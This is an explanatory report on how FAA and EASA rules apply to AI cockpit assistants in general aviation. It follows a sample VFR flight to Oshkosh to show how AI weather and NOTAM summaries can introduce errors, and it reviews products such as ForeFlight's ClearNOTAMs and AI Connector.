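# Certifying AI assistants for cockpit use in general aviation and flight training

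## What a cockpit assistant is and when it needs approval

A cockpit assistant is software that helps a pilot find, understand or act on information before or during a flight. Programs that draw charts and calculate fuel burn have done part of this job for years. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn coded weather reports into ordinary sentences, transcribe air traffic control, answer a pilot's questions and, in some products, recommend whether to fly. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, found more than a dozen companies working on AI for cockpits. Some build for airliners and military aircraft, and others for general aviation, which is civil flying other than commercial air transport and consists mainly of private flying, single-pilot business flying and flight training.

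Most regulation of cockpit assistants comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Each agency's requirements depend first on whether the assistant is part of the aircraft or runs on a device the pilot carries aboard, and then on what its maker intends it to do.

### One flight to Oshkosh

A private pilot, alone in a single-engine aircraft, wants to fly from Clermont County Airport in Ohio to Oshkosh, Wisconsin. (A reviewer tried several AI apps on this route in iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?*) The pilot has no instrument rating, the qualification for flying in cloud, so must follow visual flight rules (VFR), which set minimum visibility and distances from cloud. Before starting the engine, the pilot types a question into a tablet, asking whether the weather and the notices at Oshkosh allow a landing at four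 that afternoon.

ForeFlight, which makes a flight-planning app, describes how its connector links a pilot's account to ChatGPT or Claude. The chatbot sends a request through the connector and gets back live data, including the METAR (the coded airport weather report), the TAF (the coded airport forecast), winds aloft and, if the pilot wants it, a full briefing for the planned flight. It then summarizes ceilings, winds and trends in plain English. The pilot can ask narrower follow-up questions, such as what the crosswind is at the destination or whether there are temporary flight restrictions on the route. *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the app also offers AI translations of NOTAMs, the official notices of hazards or changes to facilities, and keeps the original coded notices available. Pilots do use chatbots for briefings. In May 2026 the FAA's safety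 team held a talk near Chicago, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Flight Planning* (FAASTeam, 2026), about getting a weather briefing from ChatGPT for the go/no-go decision.

Errors can enter at every step. Suppose the Oshkosh METAR contains the group OVC009, which means a solid cloud layer 900 feet above the airport, since METARs give cloud heights in hundreds of feet. Under US rules, a pilot flying VFR needs a ceiling of at least 1,000 feet to land at an airport like Oshkosh while its tower is open, unless the tower issues a special clearance. If the group were OVC090, the layer would be at 9,000 feet and would not prevent the landing. A summary that confuses the two can read clearly and still give the pilot the wrong answer.

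Other errors start with the data. When an airport has no weather station, ForeFlight's connector uses the nearest station's report, and the FAA's *Safety Briefing* magazine (2026) warns that low ground can have very different weather from an airport a short distance away. The head of a US aviation trade association points out in AviationPros' *Turning Data Into Decisions* (2026) that the source may also change during the flight, because the app may draw on the internet, a ground broadcast or a satellite service. These differ in content and in how often they update. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. A pilot can check a suspicious number against the METAR in a few seconds, but will notice a missing runway closure only by reading all the notices, the task the summary was meant to shorten.

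The worst likely result is that the pilot flies VFR into cloud or poor visibility. The FAA counted 180 general aviation accidents tied to such conditions from 2014 to 2023. More than 82% were fatal, and 268 people died. Investigators cited spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up, in nearly half. Bad information explains only some of these accidents. More than a quarter of the pilots had a documented briefing or clearly understood the weather ahead, and in more than 40% of the accidents the pilot showed some degree of intent to enter the cloud. An accurate assistant could therefore prevent some of these accidents but not all, and an inaccurate one could lead a careful pilot into conditions he or she would otherwise have avoided.

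### Two routes into the cockpit

Installed equipment is part of the aircraft's approved design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, says that an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must go through certification again to incorporate AI. Design approval takes one of three main forms.

A type certificate covers the design of a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. A manufacturer that built an assistant into the panel of a new model would have to show that the assistant complies as part of certifying the aircraft. A supplemental type certificate covers a major change to an already certificated design, and is the usual route for an avionics company that wants to put its product into thousands of older aircraft. A technical standard order is a minimum performance standard that the FAA publishes for a particular kind of article,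 such as a transponder. A company with an authorization under the order may make the article, but installing it in an aircraft takes a separate approval. This third route is awkward for anything new because it requires an existing standard for that kind of article. EASA uses the same three forms, with its own European technical standard orders.

Approval depends on the system's intended function, which is the applicant's statement of what the system is for. The FAA's rules for aircraft systems require the designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that the risk from any failure is acceptable. The worse the possible effect of a failure, the more evidence the designer must produce.

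The statement of function can change what a maker has to show, even for software that looks much the same to the pilot. On the Oshkosh route, the iPad Pilot News reviewer found that PilotGPT recommended against flying later in the day because of developing thunderstorms, while WxBrief compared the forecast with the pilot's own weather limits, marked the concerns and left the decision open. If the stated function is to translate weather reports, the maker needs to show that the translations are right. If the product also advises on the decision, the maker has to defend that advice without an official text to check it against. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that regulators settle such points at the start, including what decision the system may influence and what nobody should use it for.

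An assistant can also run on an electronic flight bag (EFB), a tablet or other device with apps that replace paper charts, manuals and calculations in the cockpit. For private flying, the FAA's *Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) treats a device as portable if it does not depend on the aircraft for dedicated power or navigation data, does not sit in an aircraft mount and exchanges no data with aircraft systems. A private pilot can use such a device in place of paper without formal approval if they follow the FAA's guidelines, which include checking that the information is current. If the same tablet goes into a mount in a type-certificated aircraft, the mount needs approval. That approval covers the hardware and how it attaches to the aircraft, but not whether the app reads a METAR correctly.

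### Who answers for what

Small aircraft, private flights and flying schools come under different sets of rules, and the two agencies divide them in roughly the same way.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Design of small aeroplanes and their equipment | Part 23 | CS-23 |
| Private flying | Part 91 | Part-NCO, the non-commercial operating rules |
| Pilot licences and ratings | Part 61 | Part-FCL |
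| Flying schools | Part 141 for schools with an FAA certificate; instructors may also teach under Part 61 alone | Separate rules for approved and for declared training organisations |

In Europe EASA certifies the designs, while national authorities do most of the oversight of pilots, operators and schools.

Certification and operational approval are separate. Certification applies to a product and means that an aviation regulator has found its design meets the rules. Operational approval applies to an organisation's use of a product, and some operators need it even for an ordinary tablet. The FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) explains how airlines, charter companies and certain shared-ownership operators obtain it. A charter pilot and a private pilot could therefore use identical tablets and apps, but only the charter pilot's employer would need the FAA's authorization.

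The third is the pilot's own responsibility, which applies on every flight. The US rule, eCFR's *§ 91.103 Preflight action*, requires each pilot in command to become familiar with "all available information" about the flight before it begins. The European rule is similar. The version Britain kept, the UK CAA's *NCO.OP.135 Flight preparation*, requires a pilot leaving the local area to study current weather reports and forecasts and to plan an alternative in case the weather prevents completion of the flight. Neither text lists approved apps. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, explained in 2014 that private flights, unlike airline flights, have no "official source" requirement for weather.

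The FAA also accepts that pilots brief themselves. Its *Pilot's Guide to a Preflight Briefing* (2021) defines a briefing as "the gathering and translation of weather and aeronautical information" into a form the pilot can use, which fairly describes what the Oshkosh assistant does. But the pilot is still responsible for knowing this information, and a pilot who read only a summary that left out a closed runway would have trouble arguing that he or she had met that duty.

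In its roadmap, the FAA holds that when automation takes over a task from a person, responsibility for that task shifts from the operator to the system's designer. It adds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because software is not accountable. Shifting responsibility to the designer works for installed equipment, where a named applicant has had to show the agency that the system does its job. A tablet app has no such applicant, and under the operating rules the pilot is fully responsible.

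### Machine learning, frozen models and generative models

Programmers write the rules for conventional software, but nobody writes the individual rules a machine learning model follows. Developers start with a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and supply examples of the task. For a speech transcriber, the examples would be recordings of radio calls paired with correct transcripts. A training procedure gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs match the examples well enough. The model is the function with its trained weights.

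A frozen model keeps the same weights after training. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and reserves "learning AI" for systems that keep changing in service. An agency can examine a frozen model before anyone flies with it, then examine each new version. A system that adjusts itself in flight has no fixed version to examine, and the FAA considers how to assure its safety a research question.

The chatbot on the Oshkosh pilot's tablet is frozen in this sense. A follow-up question does not change its weights; the software feeds the earlier conversation back in with the new question. The service around the model, however, can change. ForeFlight released its connector as an "Open Preview" and tells users that they may notice changes between sessions and that the form and content of the answers will change over time. For installed equipment, the FAA expects safety assurance of every new version.

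A generative model composes new text, speech or images. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, build a reply one word or fragment at a time, choosing among likely continuations, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore produce different wording. If the assistant fetches the real METAR first, a correct answer is far more likely, but the model still writes the sentence the pilot reads and could misstate the report.

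### Why conventional software is easier to check

In conventional avionics, an engineer writing software to decode the Oshkosh cloud group would start with a requirement (display the cloud height in feet), derive a more detailed one (multiply the three digits by 100), and write a line or two of code to match. A reviewer can trace each step back to the one before it, and a tester could try all thousand possible three-digit values.

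No specific line of code makes a language model turn OVC009 into "overcast at 900 feet". That behaviour is spread across the model's weights, along with everything else it can do, and the FAA roadmap acknowledges that engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to higher-level requirements. The usual failure analysis is also difficult, because a designer may be unable to identify the ways in which a trained model could misbehave. Testing still works, but only by sampling the model's behaviour. A thousand correct answers are good evidence that the model will handle similar questions, but weaker evidence that it will handle an oddly worded NOTAM unlike any of them.

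The FAA expects its existing basic rules, which require a result but leave the method open, to be adequate for frozen models. The gap is in the means of compliance, the methods an applicant uses, with the regulator's agreement, to show that it meets a rule. EASA has chosen to write AI-specific requirements, beginning with systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which would include the Oshkosh assistant. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, was still awaiting responses to public comments in September 2026. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

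### What evidence there can be

An operational evaluation is the most modest kind of evidence, and the only kind a private pilot can produce alone. The pilot tries the app in the actual cockpit to find out whether the screen is readable in sunlight, how much attention the app takes, and what happens when it shuts down. The FAA recommends this kind of evaluation for electronic flight bags. A safety assessment examines what would follow if the assistant failed or misled the pilot, and uses that to determine how reliable the assistant has to be. Development records show how the maker reached that reliability, including the requirements, the training data and how the developers selected it, the tests, and version control.

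Accuracy tests give a finished assistant many METARs, NOTAMs or radio calls with known answers and count the errors. A useful test of the Oshkosh assistant would count omissions separately from misread numbers, because pilots are much more likely to catch one than the other. Trials with pilots, in a simulator or an aircraft, measure the pilot and the assistant together, so they can show whether a busy, hurried pilot notices a wrong ceiling. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

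An applicant for installed equipment should expect to discuss most of this with the agency before approval, while the maker of a tablet app for private pilots can choose how much of it to publish.

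## What the rules ask of an app on a tablet

The FAA and EASA set light conditions for a private pilot's tablet app and stricter ones for a commercial operator's. They wrote both mainly for charts, manuals and calculators. An assistant that displays a weather report fits these rules easily, one that rewrites the report fits poorly, and one that recommends whether to fly hardly fits.

### The FAA's two circulars

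The FAA gives its guidance on flight bags in advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to comply with the rules. Pilots and operators may choose another way.

The circular for private flying, AC 91-78A, is dated February 23, 2024. It replaced the FAA's *Use of Class 1 or Class 2 Electronic Flight Bag (EFB)* (2007), and the FAA still listed it as the replacement in July 2026. AC 120-76E, dated June 12, 2024, covers airlines, charter companies and fractional ownership programs, in which several owners share aircraft that a company manages. The FAA listed it as active in June 2025. The private circular is four pages long, and the commercial one is 26 pages plus appendices.

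Under AC 91-78A, the FAA lets an app replace paper in every phase of flight on four conditions. The app cannot replace equipment that the operating rules require, such as a radio. It can display only information that is "functionally equivalent" to the paper. The pilot must verify that anything used for navigation or performance planning is current and valid. The device must not interfere with equipment the flight needs. The FAA also recommends training in the preflight checks, each function the pilot will use, when not to use the app, and how to cross-check the data entered and the results. The pilot does not have to record any of this or send it to anyone.

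### Type A, Type B and the limit on harm

Both agencies classify apps by the effect a failure could have. In the FAA's commercial circular, failure of a Type A app, such as a list of fuel prices or a log of duty hours, would have no effect on safety. Failure of a Type B app would have a minor effect, meaning roughly a small loss of safety margin or a little extra work for the crew. Type B apps can replace paper that the crew must carry, and include charts, checklists, weight-and-balance calculators, weather information and NOTAMs. Software whose failure could have a worse effect does not qualify as an EFB application. This limit justifies the exemption from certification.

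AC 91-78A uses the same categories, so they matter to private pilots too. The classification depends on what the tablet is showing. In the FAA's example, a tablet showing personal email is not an EFB, but it becomes one again when the crew opens an authorized chart app.

Anyone proposing a kind of app that isn't on the FAA's lists can send the agency a functional hazard assessment, a structured study of how a function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The app can qualify if the FAA agrees that the worst effect would be minor.

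EASA uses the same two types but adds conditions in its *Annex III to ED Decision 2019/008/R* (2019). An app cannot qualify if the crew uses it tactically, meaning for short-term decisions, to follow a route or avoid weather, terrain or traffic. It also cannot qualify if it replaces installed displays of critical systems or sends data to air traffic services. Even a listed Type B app loses its automatic classification if it has novelties that "introduce new forms of crew interaction or unusual procedures".

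Classifying a novel app starts with its possible failures, including wrong outputs that nobody detects. EASA also counts misuse, meaning human errors that the design makes reasonably likely. Crew procedures and training can count in the app's favour if they would reduce the effects. North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency still uses this scheme. Its *EFB approval checklist* (2026) has inspectors confirm either that an app is on the European list or that the operator has shown its failure conditions are no worse than minor.

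### What a commercial operator has to show

In the United States, the operator applies for one authorization covering its whole EFB program. The program must include operating procedures, training, maintenance, security and a catalogue of every app with its version. The FAA expects a demonstration period but sets no length for it. Before removing paper from the aircraft, the operator must make sure that an EFB failure cannot leave the crew without information the flight requires. The operator remains responsible for how the app performs.

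European requirements are more specific. Under *Annex V Specific Approvals [Part-SPA]* (2020), a commercial air transport operator needs an approval to use any Type B app, and its evidence must include a risk assessment. EASA's *Annex IV to ED Decision 2019/008/R* (2019) describes the trial. The operator sends its national authority a plan identifying the aircraft, the software versions and the risk assessment, then uses the app in service, normally for six months. An operator with long EFB experience or many flights can argue for a shorter trial, and the authority can ask for a longer one if the operator flies little. Where the app replaces paper, the aim is to show that it is at least as accessible, usable and reliable as the paper. An operator that wants to drop the paper immediately must also plan a simulator session that includes abnormal and emergency conditions.

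This is a sensible trial for a chart app, because the chart's publisher already controls its quality and the crew only has to find out whether the tablet delivers it properly. A trial of AI summaries would also have to test the content, and six months may be too short for that. If summaries left out something dangerous once in every 2,000 briefings, an operator with 300 flights a month would have roughly a 40% chance of meeting no such error in the trial's 1,800 flights. Crews who had stopped reading the original notices might also miss any error that did occur.

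Takeoff and landing calculators face a much stricter test. EASA expects the operator or a third party to compare their results with the flight manual across the aircraft's whole operating range, including the extreme points. The app must also be deterministic, giving the same answer every time it receives the same inputs. It must log each calculation, and the operator must keep the log for at least three months. The FAA does not allow such an app to extrapolate beyond the manual's data. A language model that generates text with some randomness would probably fail the determinism test. But neither agency applies that test to weather text, because both wrote their rules for apps that display reports written by someone else.

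Software changes are another difficulty. The FAA lets operators update a Type B app without review unless the update significantly changes training, procedures or use. When in doubt, the operator should treat the change as significant. EASA requires each operator to appoint an EFB administrator who makes sure that only valid versions are installed. Patches need no approval, but a new function or a changed calculation algorithm must go through a change procedure that the authority has approved. An operator can meet these requirements for an app that it installs itself, but not easily for a chatbot whose provider may replace the model on its own servers without telling anyone.

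### Private flying in Europe

European private pilots had no requirements for electronic flight bags before 2019. EASA's *Transposition of provisions on electronic flight bags from ICAO Annex 6* (2019) describes the aim as rules proportionate to the complexity of the operation. The rules took effect on July 9, 2019. AeroVFR's guide for private pilots (2019) summed up the rules for simpler aircraft as "what common sense would dictate".

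Under the UK CAA's *AMC2 NCO.GEN.125 Portable electronic devices (PEDs)*, the British copy of the European guidance, the pilot learns the app on the ground before using it in flight. Before each flight, the pilot checks that the app works, the battery will last and the databases are current. The pilot also carries a backup for charts and checklists, and compares a performance calculator with the flight manual before first use and after every database update. The guidance contains no similar check for weather or NOTAM text.

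Between private and commercial flying, Europe has a middle tier of rules for non-commercial flights in complex aircraft, which include jets, twin turboprops and anything above 5,700 kilograms. Operators in this tier must write formal procedures into an operations manual. Several commenters wanted them to have the same light rules as private pilots, but EASA replied that the group ranges from very small aircraft to long-range aeroplanes. An owner flying a light jet alone on business in Europe therefore needs an operations manual that includes procedures for the tablet, while AC 91-78A covers the same flight in the United States.

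| | FAA: private | FAA: commercial and fractional | EASA: private, simpler aircraft | EASA: commercial air transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | AC 91-78A | AC 120-76E | NCO.GEN.125 and its guidance | SPA.EFB.100 and its guidance |
| Approval | None | One authorization for the whole program | None | Required for Type B apps |
| Trial | Pilot's own assessment | Demonstration period, no set length | Pilot learns the app on the ground | Normally six months in service |
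| Comparison with paper | Information must be functionally equivalent | Equivalent level of safety before removing paper | Calculators against the flight manual | Equal accessibility, usability and reliability; calculators against the flight manual |
| Backup | No specific item | No loss of required information if the EFB fails | For charts and checklists | Second device, paper or other alternative |
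| Training | Recommended | Part of the operator's program | Self-taught, with a user guide | Before first use, with later checks |
| Software changes | Pilot verifies that information is current | Operator controls and tests; significant changes go to the FAA | Pilot checks database versions | Administrator controls versions; new functions go through an approved change procedure |

### The pilot's duty to know

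An app can meet every condition above and still leave the pilot without the knowledge that the operating rules require. The US preflight rule, 14 CFR 91.103, requires the pilot to know "all available information" about the flight and lists some of what that includes. For every flight, it includes runway lengths at the airports the pilot intends to use, along with takeoff and landing distances. For a flight under instrument flight rules or one that leaves the vicinity of an airport, it also includes weather reports and forecasts, fuel requirements, the alternatives if the pilot cannot complete the trip, and any delays that air traffic control has told the pilot about. All of these requirements apply to the flight from Clermont County to Oshkosh.

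The portable-device rule, 14 CFR 91.21, deals only with radio interference. It covers airline and charter aircraft, and any other aircraft flying under instrument flight rules. Before a device is used, someone (the pilot, on a private flight) must determine that it will not interfere with the navigation or communication systems. The Oshkosh pilot is flying VFR, so the rule does not apply, although the FAA tells all users to evaluate a portable device before using it in an aircraft. The European rule is broader. UK CAA's *NCO.GEN.125 Portable electronic devices*, which contains the retained text, also forbids using a device that could reduce the pilot's ability to operate the aircraft. A pilot absorbed in a conversation with a chatbot during an approach could break that rule even if the tablet caused no interference and every answer was right.

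Neither device rule covers where the information comes from. US charter operators generally have to use weather reports and forecasts from the National Weather Service or a source approved by it or the FAA. AOPA pointed out that private pilots don't have to. The FAA issues US NOTAMs, so its notice is the official text whichever app displays it. In Europe, commercial operators evaluate the organizations that supply weather to their in-flight apps. EASA adds that weather products in the required flight documentation should come only from authoritative sources or certified providers, and that nobody should alter them except to format them correctly.

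The METAR that a chatbot retrieves may be official, but the chatbot's summary of it is not. Neither FAA circular mentions AI summaries, so whether reading one can satisfy the preflight duty depends on more general texts.

Several points support a yes. The US rule sets out what the pilot must know but does not prescribe a format. The FAA's guide to self-briefing, quoted earlier, describes a briefing as gathering and translating information. For decades, pilots have also relied on summaries from Flight Service, whose briefers explain reports and forecasts in plain language by telephone. A pilot who listens to a good briefer has never had to read the coded text as well.

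However, the FAA trains and certifies those briefers and does neither for chatbots. The phrase "all available information" also covers a notice one tap away, even if the summary omits it. In a passage on keeping charts current, AC 120-76E says that familiarity with all available information includes "receipt of appropriate" NOTAMs, which suggests that pilots need the notices themselves. This is weak evidence, because the passage is about charts and the circular does not apply to private flights.

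A summary can help a pilot meet the duty but is probably not enough on its own. A pilot who uses it to find what matters, then reads the METARs, forecasts and notices for the airports on the route, has a strong case for having met the duty.

### Three functions, from display to advice

The Oshkosh assistant can show the original METAR, summarize it, or recommend whether to go. One app may do all three, depending on what the pilot asks.

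The FAA and EASA both list weather information and NOTAMs as Type B, so an app that shows their original text fits both schemes. For weather apps used in flight, EASA expects the display to separate observations from forecasts, show how old the data are and make missing information obvious. Both agencies limit such weather information to strategic use, which means a pilot can use it to plan a route around a whole line of storms but not to pick a gap between two of them.

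Summarizing makes several of the conditions hard to meet. A complete English translation of a METAR is arguably equivalent to the paper, but a digest that mentions only six of forty NOTAMs is not. The severity limit is a bigger obstacle. If the assistant reads OVC009 as 9,000 feet instead of 900 and the pilot flies into cloud, the effect is far worse than minor. An operator could argue that the error would be easy to catch because its crews must also read the original, and EASA allows credit for such procedures. But the summary then saves less time, and the credit depends on crews following the procedure when they are rushed.

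European rules contain two further obstacles. A conversation with a chatbot looks very much like a new form of crew interaction, so an operator could not rely on the Type B list alone. EASA also advises against altering required weather products, which is hard to reconcile with a model that rewrites them, unless the unaltered product stays available beside the summary. However, EASA's Type B list already includes weather "with graphical interpretation", and a model that rewords weather information also interprets it. An authority could reasonably decide either way.

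The FAA's Type B list already includes audio transcription, which AI now often performs, but "only as a supplemental reference for voice communications", so the controller's voice remains the primary source. A similar entry could allow summaries to be used only alongside the original text. That would settle how summaries are classified, but someone would still have to measure how often they are wrong.

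A recommendation to fly or stay home falls outside the listed categories because it has no paper equivalent. No paper document tells a particular pilot whether to make a particular flight. The nearest precedent is a performance calculator, which EASA expects to give a specific warning when the entries make a takeoff or landing unachievable. The calculator can do this because the flight manual supplies the right answer in advance, but no manual does so for a pilot of modest experience facing a line of developing thunderstorms at four in the afternoon.

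A commercial operator that wanted this function would have to show that wrong advice has at most a minor effect. That would be difficult for a tool that could recommend a "go" into bad weather, and easier for one that only flags conditions beyond the pilot's own limits. EASA would not accept an EFB application that gives in-flight advice on how to get around a storm cell, because that advice is tactical. AC 91-78A does not prohibit a private pilot from asking for a recommendation, since the circular covers the replacement of paper and a recommendation replaces none. This function, the least tested of the three, therefore has the fewest conditions on private use.

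### Is the light regime a good bargain?

Supporters can point to a strong record with ordinary tablet apps. A tablet gives the owner of an old aircraft current charts, weather and notices without the cost of certified avionics. AeroVFR argued that tablets, properly used, can significantly increase safety by putting complex information within the pilot's reach. DLA Piper's *FAA updates guidance on electronic flight bags* (2024), a law firm's note, credits AC 91-78A with resolving long-standing uncertainty about whether pilots could fly without paper. Neither source measured the effect on accidents, but the safety argument is plausible, and requiring a six-month trial for every private pilot would be unreasonable. Stricter rules for aviation apps might also drive pilots to general chatbots, which have less aviation knowledge and receive no more scrutiny.

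The objection is that light regulation was safe for older apps because someone had already checked what they displayed. Government offices and established publishers produce the charts. Manufacturers produce the performance data, and European pilots compare the calculator with the flight manual themselves. An AI summary is new text written for one pilot on one occasion, and only that pilot can check it.

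This objection seems right about summaries and recommendations, but meeting it does not require certification. Pilots could adapt the European check on calculators with little effort. Before relying on an app, a pilot could compare about twenty of its summaries with the original reports, and repeat the comparison after each update. This would catch frequent errors but not rare ones. The maker would also need to announce each change of model, so a general warning like ForeFlight's would not be enough.

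## AI products pilots can use and what is known of their performance

Several products already let pilots compare AI summaries with the original reports. Most are tablet apps for planning on the ground. ForeFlight is still testing transcription of air traffic control, and the most ambitious assistant, Skyryse's Skylar, works only in aircraft with the company's own flight controls. None of the makers appears to have published an error rate.

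| Product | What it does | Generative? | Where it runs | Release | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearNOTAMs (ForeFlight) | Rewrites NOTAMs in plain English | Yes | Apparently ForeFlight's servers; the pilot reads the result in the app or on the web | Summer 2026 | None needed for private flying |
| AI Connector (ForeFlight) | Gives ChatGPT or Claude access to ForeFlight data | Yes | The chatbot company's servers | Open preview | None; ForeFlight tells users it is not a certified EFB function |
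| PilotGPT | Answers questions, plans routes, advises on flights | Yes | Tablet app | On sale | None needed for private flying |
| WxBrief Copilot | Summarizes weather and compares it with the pilot's own limits | Yes | Tablet app | On sale | None needed for private flying |
| PreFlightIQ | Rates the risks of a planned flight | Probably in part | Tablet app | On sale | None needed for private flying |
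| Zee transcription (Archer and ForeFlight) | Turns radio calls into text | Speech model; transcribes what it receives | On the iPad | Initial testing, November 2026 | None needed for private flying if the iPad counts as portable |
| Skylar (Skyryse) | Monitors weather and radio, plans routes, suggests replies to controllers | Partly; adds a language model to flight software | In the aircraft | Launched October 2025 | Needed in any certificated aircraft; no approval reported at launch |

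### ClearNOTAMs

ForeFlight (2026) announced ClearNOTAMs, which translates NOTAMs into plain English, on July 14, for release after the AirVenture air show at Oshkosh. The translation is "the primary text for each NOTAM", and a tap shows the original beside it. Pilots who distrust the translations can put the original first. Individual subscribers got a three-month free trial, after which the feature is available only in the more expensive plans, including some for business flight departments and the military.

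In AIN's *Artificial Intelligence Powers New Jeppesen ForeFlight Features* (2026), a ForeFlight marketing manager joked about pilots having to read 300 notices for one flight, in a format that dates back to the teletype. He also said a colleague who had to divert with a mechanical problem got through the notices much faster because they were in English.

To see where errors could enter, suppose a notice closes one Oshkosh runway daily from 1800 to 2300 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 1 p.m. to 6 p.m. local time in summer. The pilot from Clermont County plans to land at 4 p.m., during the closure.

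The official source can itself cause problems. IATA, the airlines' trade association, collects complaints about notices each year. A recurring one in its *Airline Feedback on NOTAMs* is that some countries leave permanent notices in the system when they should have moved them into other publications. The old notices make new ones harder to find. Translating the notices makes each one easier to read but doesn't reduce their number.

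ForeFlight then has to process the notice, and Ryan reported that the pilot sees only the coded original until that is done. This is a sensible fallback, but it means the newest notices, such as a closure from the past hour, are the most likely to appear in code, in a list the pilot is used to reading in English.

ForeFlight then translates the notices, using several models for different types. According to its product page, the models are meant to extract the essential meaning while "discarding long number strings that add bloat without ...". This presumably refers mostly to things like map coordinates, but the dates and times of a runway closure are also long strings of numbers. If a translation kept the hours of a closure from 1800 to 2300 UTC but dropped the UTC label, the pilot could read them as 6 p.m. to 11 p.m. local time and wrongly expect the runway to be open at 4 p.m.

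Automated checks then evaluate the translation. If it fails, the pilot sees the original notice and the message "ClearNotam not available". This resembles a run-time monitor, a separate component that blocks an AI system's output when it falls outside set limits, and it is the best safety feature in any of the tablet products here. ForeFlight hasn't published what the checks compare, how many translations they reject, or how many wrong ones they let through. A check that confirms the runway number might not catch a missing schedule.

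The display can also hide notices. Pilots can filter them by category or activation time, pin some to the top of the list, and collapse others to a single line. These tools are useful for a list of 300, but if the software put the closure in the wrong category, a pilot filtering for runway notices wouldn't see it. ForeFlight doesn't say whether AI assigns the categories.

Finally, a pilot can misread a notice that is complete and correct. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme for aviation, published a case in which controlled airspace around an airport was inactive every night for a month, from 2000 to 0530 UTC. For such closures the NOTAM office requires a single notice covering the whole month, with a daily schedule. Pilots using a popular app read the headline, "Deactivated by NOTAM from X to Y", and missed the schedule. The organisation that issued the notice raised this with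 the app's maker and concluded that all the information was there. No AI was involved, but an AI that translated such a notice into one short sentence could make this mistake more likely, or less likely if it included the schedule.

ForeFlight's *ClearNOTAMs* (2026) describes a "Report Error" button under the translation for pilots who find a mistake. Pressing it restores the original notice for that pilot and sends the report to ForeFlight's review team. Other pilots apparently keep seeing the translation during the review. ForeFlight seems to translate each notice once for everybody, so one bad translation of the Oshkosh closure could reach every subscriber who flies there that day.

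ForeFlight says that the translations are reliable, that errors are rare, and that pilots in early testing spent much less time on notices and felt more confident that they understood them. It gives no numbers for any of this, and a fluent but wrong translation would also raise confidence. The error rate matters because pilots read so many notices. If one translation in 1,000 were wrong, and errors were independent, a pilot with 300 notices would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one wrong translation per flight. Most of those errors would concern something irrelevant, like a taxiway light at an airport the pilot won't use. At one in 100,000, the chance would be 0.3%. ForeFlight has published nothing that distinguishes between these two cases.

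### The AI Connector

Besides fetching weather and notices, the connector lets the chatbot suggest routes, calculate performance, create or edit flights and draft logbook entries. The chatbot can't delete account data or file a flight plan, and the marketing manager told AIN that ForeFlight probably won't allow filing, because a human should be involved. His best example of a good use was planning a trip with fuel stops every two hours and a lunch stop near a particular restaurant, which is tedious to do by hand. A mistake about the restaurant would be harmless.

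Weather is a different matter. The Oshkosh METAR passes through these steps on its way to the pilot:

1. The weather station reports, usually once an hour. Conditions can change between reports, and an automated station measures cloud only directly overhead.
2. ForeFlight collects the report and supplies it to the chatbot. ForeFlight warns users that data sent this way "may be delayed, cached, summarized, reformatted, or otherwise altered".
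3. The chatbot has to request the right data. It must turn "Saturday afternoon" into a date and a time in UTC, and choose the right airport. If the pilot hasn't selected the connector, the chatbot may answer without any live data at all.
4. The model composes an answer, and can confuse OVC009 with OVC090 or leave out the ceiling.
5. The pilot reads the answer in ChatGPT or Claude. Checking it properly means opening ForeFlight and finding the METAR there.

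ForeFlight also suggests having the chatbot fetch a briefing every two hours and report only what has changed. If the model overlooks a new flight restriction, the pilot receives no message, just as if there were no new restriction.

ForeFlight (2026) states in its June 24 terms for the ChatGPT version that it does not control, review or guarantee anything the chatbot writes. ForeFlight's ClearNOTAMs and its ChatGPT connector can describe the same notice, but only the ClearNOTAMs description goes through the company's automated checks.

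The terms go much further. Under the heading "not for flight", ForeFlight tells users not to rely on the connector for flight planning, weather, NOTAMs, fuel, performance or decisions in the air. But in its launch announcement, it invites pilots to ask about the weather for a Saturday flight and about flight restrictions along the route. Some tension between legal terms and marketing is normal, but these completely contradict each other about what the product is for. An applicant for installed equipment could not do this, because it has to declare the equipment's intended function.

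ForeFlight's support page has a more useful warning, that language models ForeFlight connects to "may misinterpret, omit, or inaccurately present information". It correctly includes omission but again gives no frequency. Independent researchers who wanted to measure the frequency might have trouble with the terms, which prohibit using the connector's data or answers to "evaluate" or "benchmark" an AI model. The clause seems aimed at people developing competing models. A pilot comparing twenty answers with the official reports is surely in no danger, but a university planning to publish results would want to ask ForeFlight first.

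The chief executive of Jeppesen ForeFlight, as the company is now called, shares some of the doubts. "General AI is confident, but often wrong," he said in the July announcement of the company's AI platform, Airflow (Jeppesen ForeFlight, 2026). The company promises that everything Airflow produces will carry the "certified accuracy" of its aviation data, but a generative model can misstate an accurate METAR. Airflow's first product for general aviation is the link to general chatbots.

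### Dedicated briefers

According to PilotGPT's *Aviation-GPT AI Built for Pilots*, its answers draw on live weather, federal regulations and data on more than 5,000 US airports. In the app store, the company calls PilotGPT an "AI copilot", a label the FAA rejects in its roadmap, and says pilots can change a route by chatting. PilotGPT costs $479.99 a year.

WxBrief Copilot costs $9.99 a month for 15 summaries, or $14.99 for unlimited use. PreFlightIQ starts at $2.99 a month for ten assessments. It takes the flight plan from ForeFlight, breaks the flight into risk factors, and marks each one green, yellow, red or unknown. The "unknown" rating is a good idea because it shows the pilot where the app lacks information, which a paragraph of prose rarely makes as clear.

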